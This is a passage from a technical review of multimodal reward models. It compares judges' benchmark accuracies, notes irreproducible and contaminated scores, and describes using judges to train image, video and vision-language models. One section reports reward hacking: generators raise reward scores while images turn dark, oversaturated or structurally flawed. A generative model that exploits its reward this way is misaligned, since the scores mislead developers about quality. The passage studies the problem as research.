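Hu and colleagues suggest that several reward models judge newer images less well because they were trained on images from older generators. GPT-4o's results support this. UnifiedReward with the Qwen2.5-VL-7B backbone fell from 76.0% on GenAI-Bench's images to 59.8% on the newer ones, while GPT-4o scored 59.6% and 60.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy held steady even though it was one of the nine filter judges, so the filter should have removed many pairs that GPT-4o would have judged correctly.

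Old training data can't be the whole explanation, though. PickScore was trained on images that users generated in 2023 or earlier, but it beat HPSv2 and came within 1.2 points of UnifiedReward. The newer prompts are also harder. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, every judge did worst on prompts from WISE, a set that tests background knowledge, with accuracies from 47% to 66%. A larger model probably has more of that knowledge, whichever generator made the images.

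The filter removes easy pairs, so the scores, including UnifiedReward's 59.8%, understate how accurate the judges are on ordinary pairs. For example, a judge that gets 38 of 40 easy pairs and 36 of 60 hard pairs right is 74% accurate on all 100 pairs but 60% accurate on the hard ones.

The filter may also have favored judges that were not on the panel, such as Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3-VL models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was on the panel, so the filter removed pairs that it and the other panel members judged correctly, which probably also lowered the scores of models fine-tuned from it. But GPT-5 was on the panel too and still beat Qwen3-VL-32B by 6.4 points on generated images, so the panel's makeup doesn't explain the whole ranking.

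In December 2025, the trained judges were at a disadvantage partly because their backbones were a generation older than the prompted models. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about UnifiedReward's size, scored 59.4% on generated images without reward training. When Wang and colleagues later built UnifiedReward-Flex on Qwen3-VL, it reached 69.2%, about ten points above the prompted 8B model and five above the 32B one, so preference training still helps a good deal on a newer backbone.

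### Where strong judges still fail

Even the best prompted judges did much worse when one generator had made both outputs. On generated images, GPT-5 agreed with people on 75.6% of pairs from different models and 66.8% of pairs from the same model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Accuracy on same-model pairs matters more to a developer who wants to improve a generator, because that work consists of comparing the generator's own outputs. Hu and colleagues don't give this breakdown for trained reward models. UnifiedReward may do especially badly on same-model pairs, because each HPD pair in its training set contains images from two different generators.

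Prompted judges also favored answers with pictures. On reasoning problems where one answer included an image and the other was only text, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the answer with the image was better, but only 38.9% when the text-only answer was better. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 17.9 points. A judge can therefore evaluate text and images well separately and still be biased when comparing one with the other. UnifiedReward's format doesn't include such comparisons, and Hu and colleagues knew of no reward model built for interleaved outputs.

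Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts from the same judge improved the GPT and Gemini models by about one point and did not improve the Qwen3-VL models.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a higher benchmark score makes a judge more useful. For each prompt, a model produced eight outputs, and a judge picked one through a knockout tournament. The researchers then scored the winners on a separate test for each of the four tasks. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, rose from 32% to 45%.

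Across seven judges, the correlation between benchmark score and final quality was above 0.8 for every combination of task and generator. With so few judges, a single correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.97. The same pattern across all eight combinations is more convincing, although the same judges appear in each. All seven were prompted models, so the experiment doesn't show that the benchmark predicts the usefulness of UnifiedReward or HPSv3.

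Li and colleagues found no relationship between their trained heads' scores on VL-RewardBench and how well the heads chose answers. They generated 16 answers to each of a set of hard questions about photographs, then compared several ways of choosing one. Choosing with the 2B head beat taking the most common answer by 10.8 points. Choosing with the 8B head beat it by 7.2, even though the 8B head had the higher score on VL-RewardBench.

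In another experiment, they trained a head on the generator's own successes and failures, as labeled by an automatic checker. Choosing captions with this head reduced the rate of captions that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points. The head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, lower than that of the heads trained on damaged captions, even though those heads hadn't reduced the rate. The checker that supplied the labels also measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

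The two findings are compatible because Hu and colleagues' judges ranged widely in general ability, while Li and colleagues' heads scored within seven points of one another on VL-RewardBench. A much stronger model will usually do better on both a benchmark and a selection task, but a small lead on a benchmark is a poor reason to prefer one judge. A developer can learn more by testing both judges on outputs from the model they want to improve.

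### Reading the Omni-RewardBench rankings

Omni-RewardBench, which has a written criterion for each judgment, provides another comparison of the three kinds of judge. The table shows Jin and colleagues' results with ties counted. The last column averages the seven tasks without audio, the only ones that every judge in the table completed.

| Judge | Text answers to text prompts | Generated images | Generated videos | Edited images | Seven shared tasks |
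|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 42.9 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| HPSv2 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 | 42.4 | 59.3 |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 75.3 | 58.4 | 64.1 | 59.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B, prompted | 77.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 65.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 76.7 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 78.2 | 59.3 | 65.0 | 69.9 | 67.8 |

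HPSv2 ranks first on generated images, although it doesn't take the criterion as input. Familiarity with the images might help it, because Jin and colleagues took some of them from HPDv2, HPSv2's training dataset. Their annotators wrote new labels, so HPSv2 could have trained on some test images but not on their labels. Omni-RewardModel-BT also trained on about 59,000 pairs from HPDv2, so it may share any such advantage. The 5.5-point gap between the two models is uncertain because it is based on only about 67 distinct pairs of images. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has newer images, HPSv2 scored five points lower than UnifiedReward.

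UnifiedReward ranks first on generated videos. PickScore, an image scorer that also does not use the criteria, comes second in the table, so this task may test criteria-following as poorly as the image task does. The videos come from GenAI-Bench, so this result is not independent of UnifiedReward's earlier win there. UnifiedReward does worst on edited images, a task missing from its training data.

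GPT-4o leads on the seven tasks that it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both attempted. Jin and colleagues call Claude the strongest proprietary model because its overall average is 66.5%, compared with 64.6% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's average includes two audio tasks that Claude didn't attempt, and it scored 44.5% on one of them. Omni-RewardModel-BT, which has 8 billion parameters, has a published average of 65.4% that also includes audio. On the seven shared tasks, it averages 64.8%, about level with Gemma-3-27B and three points behind GPT-4o. On both audio tasks, it beat every other model that attempted them.

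*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, ACL 2026) introduces a second benchmark with the same name as Jin and colleagues' benchmark, but scores on the two aren't comparable. It tests generative judges on text, audio and visual inputs. Chan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 models and found that they often misperceived an input, relied too heavily on one medium, or failed to combine information from several media. Benchmark scores correlated with downstream performance at 0.94 on familiar kinds of data and 0.72 on unfamiliar kinds.

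### One model, several published scores

Papers also report different scores for the same model on the same test. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran several released reward models because the models' published totals didn't match their category scores. The table compares UnifiedReward's VL-RewardBench results in three papers.

| Paper | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro |
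|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UnifiedReward paper | 60.6 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| MSRL | 76.5 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 70.8 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 45.9 | 66.6 | 64.0 | 58.8 |

The general score varies by more than 30 points. Different versions, backbones, prompts or ways of extracting the verdict might explain some of this. Wang, Huo and colleagues copied the figures in the MSRL row from an earlier paper, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the released model themselves.

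The disagreement can reverse a ranking. The next table covers Multimodal RewardBench, the older test of text answers about images. MSRL averages four groups of questions, so the DT2IT-MRM column averages that paper's category scores with the same formula.

| Judge | MSRL | DT2IT-MRM, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 64.0 | 48.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.5 | 59.6 |
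| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 91.1 | – |

UnifiedReward-Think scores ten points higher than UnifiedReward in MSRL but ten points lower in DT2IT-MRM. The lower result is mainly because it got 45.9% of the safety questions right in DT2IT-MRM, compared with 81.5% in MSRL. These two papers therefore don't establish whether written reasoning improved UnifiedReward on this test.

Some errors spread when researchers copy scores from other papers. Zang and colleagues probably misprinted LLaVA-Critic's score on general questions, and MSRL and DT2IT-MRM repeat that score. In MSRL, the score also raised LLaVA-Critic's macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench to 50.7%, from the 44.0% that Zang and colleagues reported.

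R1-Reward shows how much the test procedure can affect a score. Its published macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench is 71.4%, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured 46.6%. They found that the original evaluation always placed the correct answer first. The model also often repeated itself until the evaluation program could no longer find a verdict. Later comparisons, including the table in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), still report the higher score.

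Omni-RewardModel-BT's published overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench is 76.3%, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured 72.0% when they ran it. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Li and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap RLAIF-V, a preference dataset that supplied 83,000 of Omni-RewardModel-BT's training pairs. Models they trained on RLAIF-V got about 80% of the overlapping pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it. An advantage of that size on a quarter of the test would add four or five percentage points to overall accuracy.

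### The leading judges in 2026

Among named systems, a prompted model scores highest on generated images. Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 75.1% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, or 78.9% with the rubric from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*. The leaderboard site Wizwand's *MMRB* page lists a best score of 80.2%, but without the system's name.

*RubricRM* (August 2026) presents the strongest small judge of generated images, a 9-billion-parameter specialist that applies criteria suited to each comparison. The model scored 72.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, ahead of UnifiedReward-Flex and GPT-5 (70.5%). Its claim to lead all reward models on GenAI-Bench, with 74.1%, is weaker because UnifiedReward's own paper reports 76.0% with the 7B Qwen2.5-VL backbone and 79.0% with the 32B one.

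*RubricRM* uses a separate 9B model for edited images, which scored 75.4% on the image-editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted as a judge, is probably still more accurate. *RubricRM* reports 74.9% for it, but Hu and colleagues report that same score for the older Gemini 3 Pro, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* measured 77.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Prompted models also lead in other tests of edited images. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro reached 87.1%, a newer specialist called PVC-Judge 81.8%, prompted Qwen3-VL-8B 73.1% and EditReward 67.4%. Despite its strong result on Multimodal RewardBench 2, EditReward was close to chance on changes of background or color tone, though it scored 92.4% on edited charts.

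Open models are also becoming better judges without reward training, so a specialist built on last year's backbone can quickly lose its advantage to a new general-purpose model. On the reward test for edited images in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 57.9%. The newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 71.8% in its better configuration, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 74.3%.

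For text answers about images, which model scores highest depends on the test. On VL-RewardBench, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' own specialist, an 8-billion-parameter discriminative model, scored 83.5% overall, compared with 70.2% for GPT-5.2. Weighting the category scores in MSRL by the number of questions in each category gives 77.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 76.8% for the unified MSRL model. BaseReward's published score is 82.2%, but its category scores don't match that total, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say its results can't be reproduced without the missing model and data.

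On Multimodal RewardBench, however, Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.1%, well ahead of the specialist DT2IT-MRM at 82.8% by the same four-group average. DT2IT-MRM was weakest on code, at 52.6%, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute to a lack of code pairs in their training data. It was strongest at spotting hallucinations, which make up 60% of VL-RewardBench.

Speed is another reason to train a specialist. *You Only Judge Once* presents a 4-billion-parameter judge that scores all the candidate answers to a question in one pass, instead of processing each separately. With eight answers, this could cut computation by up to a factor of eight. The judge also had the highest average score among open models on six tests of text answers about images and videos.

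Unified models are most competitive on generated videos. UnifiedReward-Think scored 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, and MSRL scored 80.1% with one verdict per pair and 82.0% with a vote among sixteen. *RewardVerse* (September 2026) still included UnifiedReward and its reasoning version among the six leading video reward models in its comparison. MSRL's VideoGen-RewardBench table includes no proprietary judge newer than GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether the Gemini models that lead on images would also lead on video.

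## Using the scores to train other models

Developers build reward models mainly to train other models, and training tests a reward model harder than a benchmark does. A benchmark uses a fixed set of outputs, but a model in training keeps shifting its outputs toward higher scores, which can expose flaws in the reward model that no benchmark pair reveals.

### Pair ranking and point sifting

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Wang and colleagues use UnifiedReward to choose these pairs in two stages, which they call pair ranking and point sifting. The model being trained produces ten outputs for a prompt. UnifiedReward compares them in five pairs, then scores all ten. The highest-scoring winner becomes the preferred output, and the lowest-scoring loser becomes the rejected one.

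Suppose an image generator makes six images of "a red apple beside two green pears", and UnifiedReward judges them as follows.

| Pair | Winner and its score | Loser and its score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 4.2 | B, 2.9 |
| C and D | D, 3.6 | C, 4.5 |
| E and F | E, 3.1 | F, 1.8 |

C has the highest score of all six images, but it lost to D in UnifiedReward's pairwise comparison. A method that used only scores would make C the preferred image. The two-stage method excludes C because it is not among the winners, and makes A the preferred image and F the rejected one. The generator then trains on A and F, so C has no effect on it.

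The first stage, ranking, matters only when it contradicts the scores or breaks a tie. Otherwise, the image with the highest score always wins its pair and the one with the lowest always loses. In Wang and colleagues' test on the image generator SDXL, PickScore rose from 57.8 to 60.9 with scores alone, to 62.9 with ranking alone and to 68.3 with both. Because adding ranking made such a large difference, contradictions and ties are probably common. Random pairs raised PickScore to only 58.3 and lowered the other two measures, HPSv2 and ImageReward.

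### The DPO loss for diffusion models

A model that writes text can learn from these pairs with the standard DPO loss. For a diffusion model, training adds random noise to both images and has the model predict that noise. The loss compares its errors with those of a frozen reference model:

Loss = −log σ( −β × [ (e_w − r_w) − (e_l − r_l) ] )

- e_w is the squared error of the model in training when it predicts the noise added to the preferred image.
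- r_w is the reference model's squared error on the same noisy image.
- e_l and r_l are the corresponding errors on the rejected image.
- β sets how much a given change in error counts. Wang and colleagues set it to 5,000 and treat a further weighting, which depends on the amount of noise, as constant.

As in the standard version, the loss starts at 0.69. Suppose training then lowers the error on the preferred image from 0.1000 to 0.0999 and raises the error on the rejected image from 0.1200 to 0.1201. The brackets then contain −0.0002. Multiplying this by −5,000 gives 1.0, and the loss falls to 0.31. β has to be large because the errors change so little.

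The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so it would also be 0.31 if the error rose by 0.0001 on the preferred image and by 0.0003 on the rejected one. A generator can therefore get worse at reconstructing the preferred images while its loss falls.

### Results with DPO

Wang and colleagues trained four models this way, one for each of UnifiedReward's tasks. The table compares them with the untrained models and with versions trained on preference pairs from another source.

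| Model and test | Untrained | Other source of pairs | UnifiedReward's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, PickScore | 43.2 | 54.3 (Pick-a-Pic) | 63.3 |
| SDXL-Turbo, ImageReward | 0.82 | 0.93 (Pick-a-Pic) | 1.05 |
| T2V-Turbo, VBench total | 81.0 | 81.8 (VideoDPO) | 82.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVABench | 90.3 | 100.3 (LLaVA-Critic) | 101.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MathVista | 62.6 | 63.2 (LLaVA-Critic) | 62.9 |
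| LLaVA-Video, MSRVTT | 52.8 | 56.8 (Houd-DPO) | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-Video, Video-MME | 63.3 | 63.0 (Houd-DPO) | 63.5 |

The image generator SDXL-Turbo was trained separately on UnifiedReward's preference pairs and on about 851,000 human choices from Pick-a-Pic. UnifiedReward's pairs came from only 14,000 of Pick-a-Pic's captions, but they worked better, even as measured by PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic. They consisted of SDXL-Turbo's own images, while Pick-a-Pic's images came from other generators, so they were more relevant to the mistakes SDXL-Turbo makes. The result therefore doesn't mean that UnifiedReward judges images better than people do.

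The video generator T2V-Turbo scored 0.3 points higher when trained using UnifiedReward's scores than when trained on VideoDPO's pairs. UnifiedReward itself learned to rank videos from those pairs, so the two sources aren't independent.

The LLaVA-OneVision comparison tests the judges more directly, because UnifiedReward and LLaVA-Critic worked from the same images and questions. UnifiedReward's pairs gave better results on nine of ten tests. Wang and colleagues claim all ten, but LLaVA-Critic's pairs did slightly better on MathVista. The largest difference was 3.4 points on LLaVABench-Wilder, a test of open-ended answers. On LLaVABench, DPO gained eleven points with UnifiedReward's pairs and ten with LLaVA-Critic's. AI models grade the open-ended tests, and Zang and colleagues' experience with IXC-2.5-Reward suggests that longer answers may account for some of the gain.

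LLaVA-Video improved by 8 to 12 points on three video tests where GPT-3.5 graded open-ended answers, but by only 0.2 to 1.4 points on three multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues note that the training pairs included no multiple-choice questions. Training may also have changed how the model phrases its answers more than how well it understands videos.

### Which judge gives the best training signal?

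In a separate experiment on SDXL, Wang and colleagues kept the generator and training procedure the same and changed only the judge, the model that chose the pairs. The image-only judge is a version of UnifiedReward trained only on generated images, with a matched training budget.

| Judge that chose the pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained SDXL) | 57.8 | 32.6 | 0.84 |
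| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 33.0 | 0.92 |
| Image-only judge | 66.1 | 33.5 | 1.04 |
| UnifiedReward | 68.3 | 34.5 | 1.09 |

UnifiedReward gave the best result on all three measures, so training the judge jointly on other tasks made its scores more useful for training other models. The image-only judge still achieved about 80% of UnifiedReward's gain on PickScore and ImageReward, and 46% of it on HPSv2.

The table's three measures, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, are all reward models, so it doesn't show how people would rate the images. All three learned from human choices between generated images, as did UnifiedReward and the image-only judge, but GPT-4o had no such training. The two trained judges may have beaten GPT-4o partly because they favor the same kinds of images as the scoring models. This problem is smaller when comparing UnifiedReward with the image-only judge. Even so, HPSv2 did little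 better than guessing on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so a small rise in its score is weak evidence of a better image.

The PickScore figures are also hard to interpret because they don't use the scorer's normal scale. In a later paper by the same first author, the generator FLUX scores about 22 on PickScore, while the figures here range from 40 to 70. Without knowing the conversion, a reader can't tell whether a lead of 2.2 points would be visible.

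### GRPO on FLUX

Wang and colleagues also used UnifiedReward's scores directly as the reward in GRPO, to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev.

| Reward used in training | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained FLUX) | 34.40 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 33.35 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| PickScore | 33.61 | 1.32 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 34.43 | 1.38 | 6.31 |

Training made the images more attractive but barely improved their match to the prompt, with the CLIP score for that match rising by only 0.03. Training with HPSv2 or PickScore also made the images more attractive, but it worsened the match.

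CLIP is a crude measure, and UnifiedReward does better on more detailed tests. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues report that the same kind of training raised FLUX from 62.9% to 67.3% on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colors and positions. But they present the trained model as an example of training gone wrong. It is probably the same model as the one in the table, because the ImageReward and aesthetic scores for FLUX, with and without UnifiedReward training, are identical in both papers.

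### When scores rise and quality falls

As FLUX's score from UnifiedReward rose, its images shifted toward an unnaturally dark style. Training with HPSv2 failed faster. The HPSv2 score also kept rising, but colors became heavily oversaturated and image quality collapsed around step 160.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward over-optimization, also called reward hacking, as reward scores increasing while people judge the images to be worse. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and it learned to do so from ordinary outputs. If it slightly overrates dark images, a generator can raise its score by making every image darker, until the images no longer resemble those the reward model learned from.

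FLUX scored higher on ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic score after training with UnifiedReward, even though Wang and colleagues could see the dark style in the trained model's images. The SDXL results rely on the same kind of measure, so a similar problem could have gone undetected there.

The side effects depend on the reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that, late in training, its generator began to add people to scenes that didn't call for them and to drift toward animation. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. Training with HPS led to garish colors, and training with an object detector led to plain scenes with one object in the middle. Every reward also let through structural errors, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's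 head.

To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image containing such an error and one without. UnifiedReward scored the correct image higher in 86 pairs and the flawed one higher in 24. In the other 92, or 46%, it gave both the same score. When its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward, which rarely gave ties. Tied scores therefore seem to be a weakness of UnifiedReward's pointwise scoring, as the results from prompted judges on Omni-Reward's benchmark suggested. If an image of a normal hand and one of a six-fingered hand get the same score, GRPO training does not discourage the error.

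To fix this, Hong and colleagues add a reward for images without structural errors, based on a vision-language model with an optimized prompt. Adding it to HPS raised Janus-Pro's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Combining HPS with the object detector helped only partly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* recommends stronger penalties for moving away from the original model, which delay the problem but don't fix the flawed reward. Ma and colleagues list fragile reward design as one of three main obstacles to using reinforcement learning with diffusion models in practice.

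### Win rates instead of scores

*Pref-GRPO* blames over-optimization on the way GRPO magnifies tiny score differences, which it calls an "illusory advantage". Its solution is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward:

Win rate = number of other images it beats / (group size − 1)

Suppose there are four images, and A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO then normalizes these as usual, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

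Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but GRPO divides by the spread in both cases. Any four images that the judge can put in a consistent order get the same four advantages, even if the images are almost identical, so win rates also magnify trivial differences.

A more convincing benefit of win rates is that they limit the influence of a single extreme score. Suppose seven images score between 3.00 and 3.06, and an eighth scores 3.50 because it is unusually dark. The dark image gets an advantage of about 2.6 with scores but 1.5 with win rates, which is the most any image can get in a fully ranked group of eight. The generator is therefore rewarded less for an output that exploits a quirk of the judge.

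Wang and colleagues tested the effect of using win rates separately from the effect of using a better judge. They first converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, then used UnifiedReward-Think to compare the images directly. UniGenBench, introduced in the same paper, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements in their prompts.

| Reward for FLUX | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
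|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think's comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Using win rates alone greatly reduced the dark style, which supports the method. But it added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while changing the judge added 5.1. The new judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is given both images and is also trained to reason, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 5.1 points came from each difference.

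These results are more persuasive than the SDXL ones because UniGenBench checks requirements instead of predicting preferences. Gemini's judgments matched the majority of five people in 83% of 400 test cases. The largest gains were in rendering text (34.4% to 47.1%) and logical reasoning (32.1% to 44.1%). The method also tolerated some noise, since reversing a random 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.9%. However, random errors do less harm than a consistent bias, which pushes every update in the same direction.

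Wang and colleagues have since used UnifiedReward-Flex in the same framework to train both image generators and the video generators Wan2.1 and Wan2.2.

### The cost of judging a group

Comparing every pair becomes expensive as the group grows. The table gives the number of times the judge has to run.

| Method | Runs for N outputs | Runs for 8 outputs | Runs for 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each output | N | 8 | 16 |
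| Pair ranking and point sifting | 1.5 × N | 12 | 24 |
| Comparing every pair once | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Comparing every pair in both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 | 240 |
| Scoring all outputs together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Running many comparisons in parallel reduces the delay. In *Pref-GRPO*'s timings, judging groups of eight images took 3 seconds per training step with scores and 7 with comparisons. With sixteen images, scores took 5 seconds and comparisons took 22, about 4.4 times as long for 7.5 times as many runs. These timings used four GPUs dedicated to the judge. They correspond to one comparison per pair, so any tendency of the judge to favor the image shown first would bias the win rates.

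The single-pass judge in *You Only Judge Once* avoids repeated runs by reading all the answers in one input, with a marker between them. Its loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two answers to N:

Loss = −log( exp(score of the best answer) / sum of exp(score) over all N answers )

Judging answers together saves more computation when they share more of the input. Suppose a picture takes up 2,000 tokens and each of four answers takes up 500. Judging the answers separately means processing 10,000 tokens, while judging them together means processing 4,000, or 2.5 times fewer. With a 20,000-token video instead of the picture, judging them together means processing 3.7 times fewer tokens. The measured speedups for four answers were about 2.0 times for images and up to 3.9 times for videos.

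Joint scoring also improved training. The researchers used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B, a model that answers questions about images and videos, sampling four answers per question. On WildVision, a test of open-ended answers, its win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with a judge that scored answers together and to 55.8% with one that scored them separately. On LLaVABench, its score rose 4.6 points with the joint judge and fell 0.8 with the separate one. But the separate judge was much less accurate when both judges were built on Molmo2-4B and trained on the same data, averaging 54.0% to the joint judge's 64.8%. When they were built on Qwen3-VL-4B, the separate judge averaged 63.0% and the joint judge 65.1%, so joint scoring may help other models less.

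The model processes its input from left to right, so it scores the last answer with all the others as context but the first with none of them. Shuffling the answers during training discourages a preference for one position, but the model still scores whichever answer comes first without that context.

*You Only Judge Once* judges only written answers. Judging candidates together would save less computation for generated images, because each candidate is a different picture that the judge has to process anyway. A joint run would save only the repeated caption and instructions over scoring images one by one, but it would save much more over judging every pair of eight images, which processes each image seven times.

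### Breaking the prompt into questions

In 2026, some researchers moved away from preference-trained judges for image generators. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that training on preference data narrows what a general-purpose model can judge. They leave the model as it is and ask it simpler questions.

Their example is the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". In one image the tree hides part of the bench, and in the other it doesn't. Qwen3-VL-30B gave both images 0.848 when asked to rate overall quality. When asked whether the tree partially hides the bench, it assigned "yes" a probability of 0.914 for the correct image and 0.592 for the other.

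The full method starts with a language model that turns each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions. Some concern the content, such as whether there are two pears, and others concern quality, such as whether the shapes are complete. The questions have to be about visible things, so "Is the coffee hot?" becomes "Is there steam rising from the cup?" Qwen3-VL then answers each question about the image:

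Score for a question = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Reward = √(average content score × average quality score)

Taking the square root of the product lowers the score when content and quality are uneven. An image with 0.9 for content and 0.4 for quality gets 0.60, while one with 0.65 for both gets 0.65. A simple average would give both images 0.65. Using probabilities instead of a plain yes or no also breaks most ties, and it raised the GenEval score from 84.0% to 85.1%.

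Huang and colleagues used different rewards to train Bagel, a model for both understanding and generating images. TIIF-Bench tests how well images follow short and long prompts.

| Reward for Bagel | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Overall rating by Qwen3-VL | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
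| Questions answered by Qwen3-VL | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

Training with UnifiedReward gave Bagel its best result on short prompts but made it slightly worse on long prompts and GenEval. Only the questions improved all three. Long prompts contain more details to check, and a single score can hide a missing detail. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training with the questions beat training with PickScore on all three tests, including GenEval, where the scores were 86.0% and 80.4%.

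The gap between the questions and UnifiedReward is partly due to the size of the judge, since Qwen3-VL-30B is larger and newer than the original UnifiedReward. The last two rows use the same model, so comparing them avoids this problem. Asking questions instead of asking for an overall rating added 1.6 points on long prompts and 3.4 on GenEval, and made almost no difference on short prompts.

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with ten yes-or-no criteria per prompt, which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and checked. Training a 3.8-billion-parameter generator on these criteria raised its GenEval score from 76.2% to 84.7%, compared with 80.0% for UnifiedReward and 80.9% for plain CLIP. UnifiedReward lowered counting accuracy from 45.6% to 41.6%, while the criteria raised it to 61.3%. On a much smaller generator, UnifiedReward came second overall, with 57.3% compared with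 60.1% for the criteria, but did slightly better on counting.

The choice of tests favors the question-based methods. GenEval and TIIF-Bench mostly check whether an image contains what the prompt describes, as do most of the questions, and Huang and colleagues based their training prompts on TIIF-Bench's categories. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward were also trained on which images people find attractive, which counts for little on these tests. A developer whose users complain about missing objects has good reason to use questions, but the evidence doesn't yet show that questions are better than a preference-trained judge at predicting which of two correct images people would rather look at.
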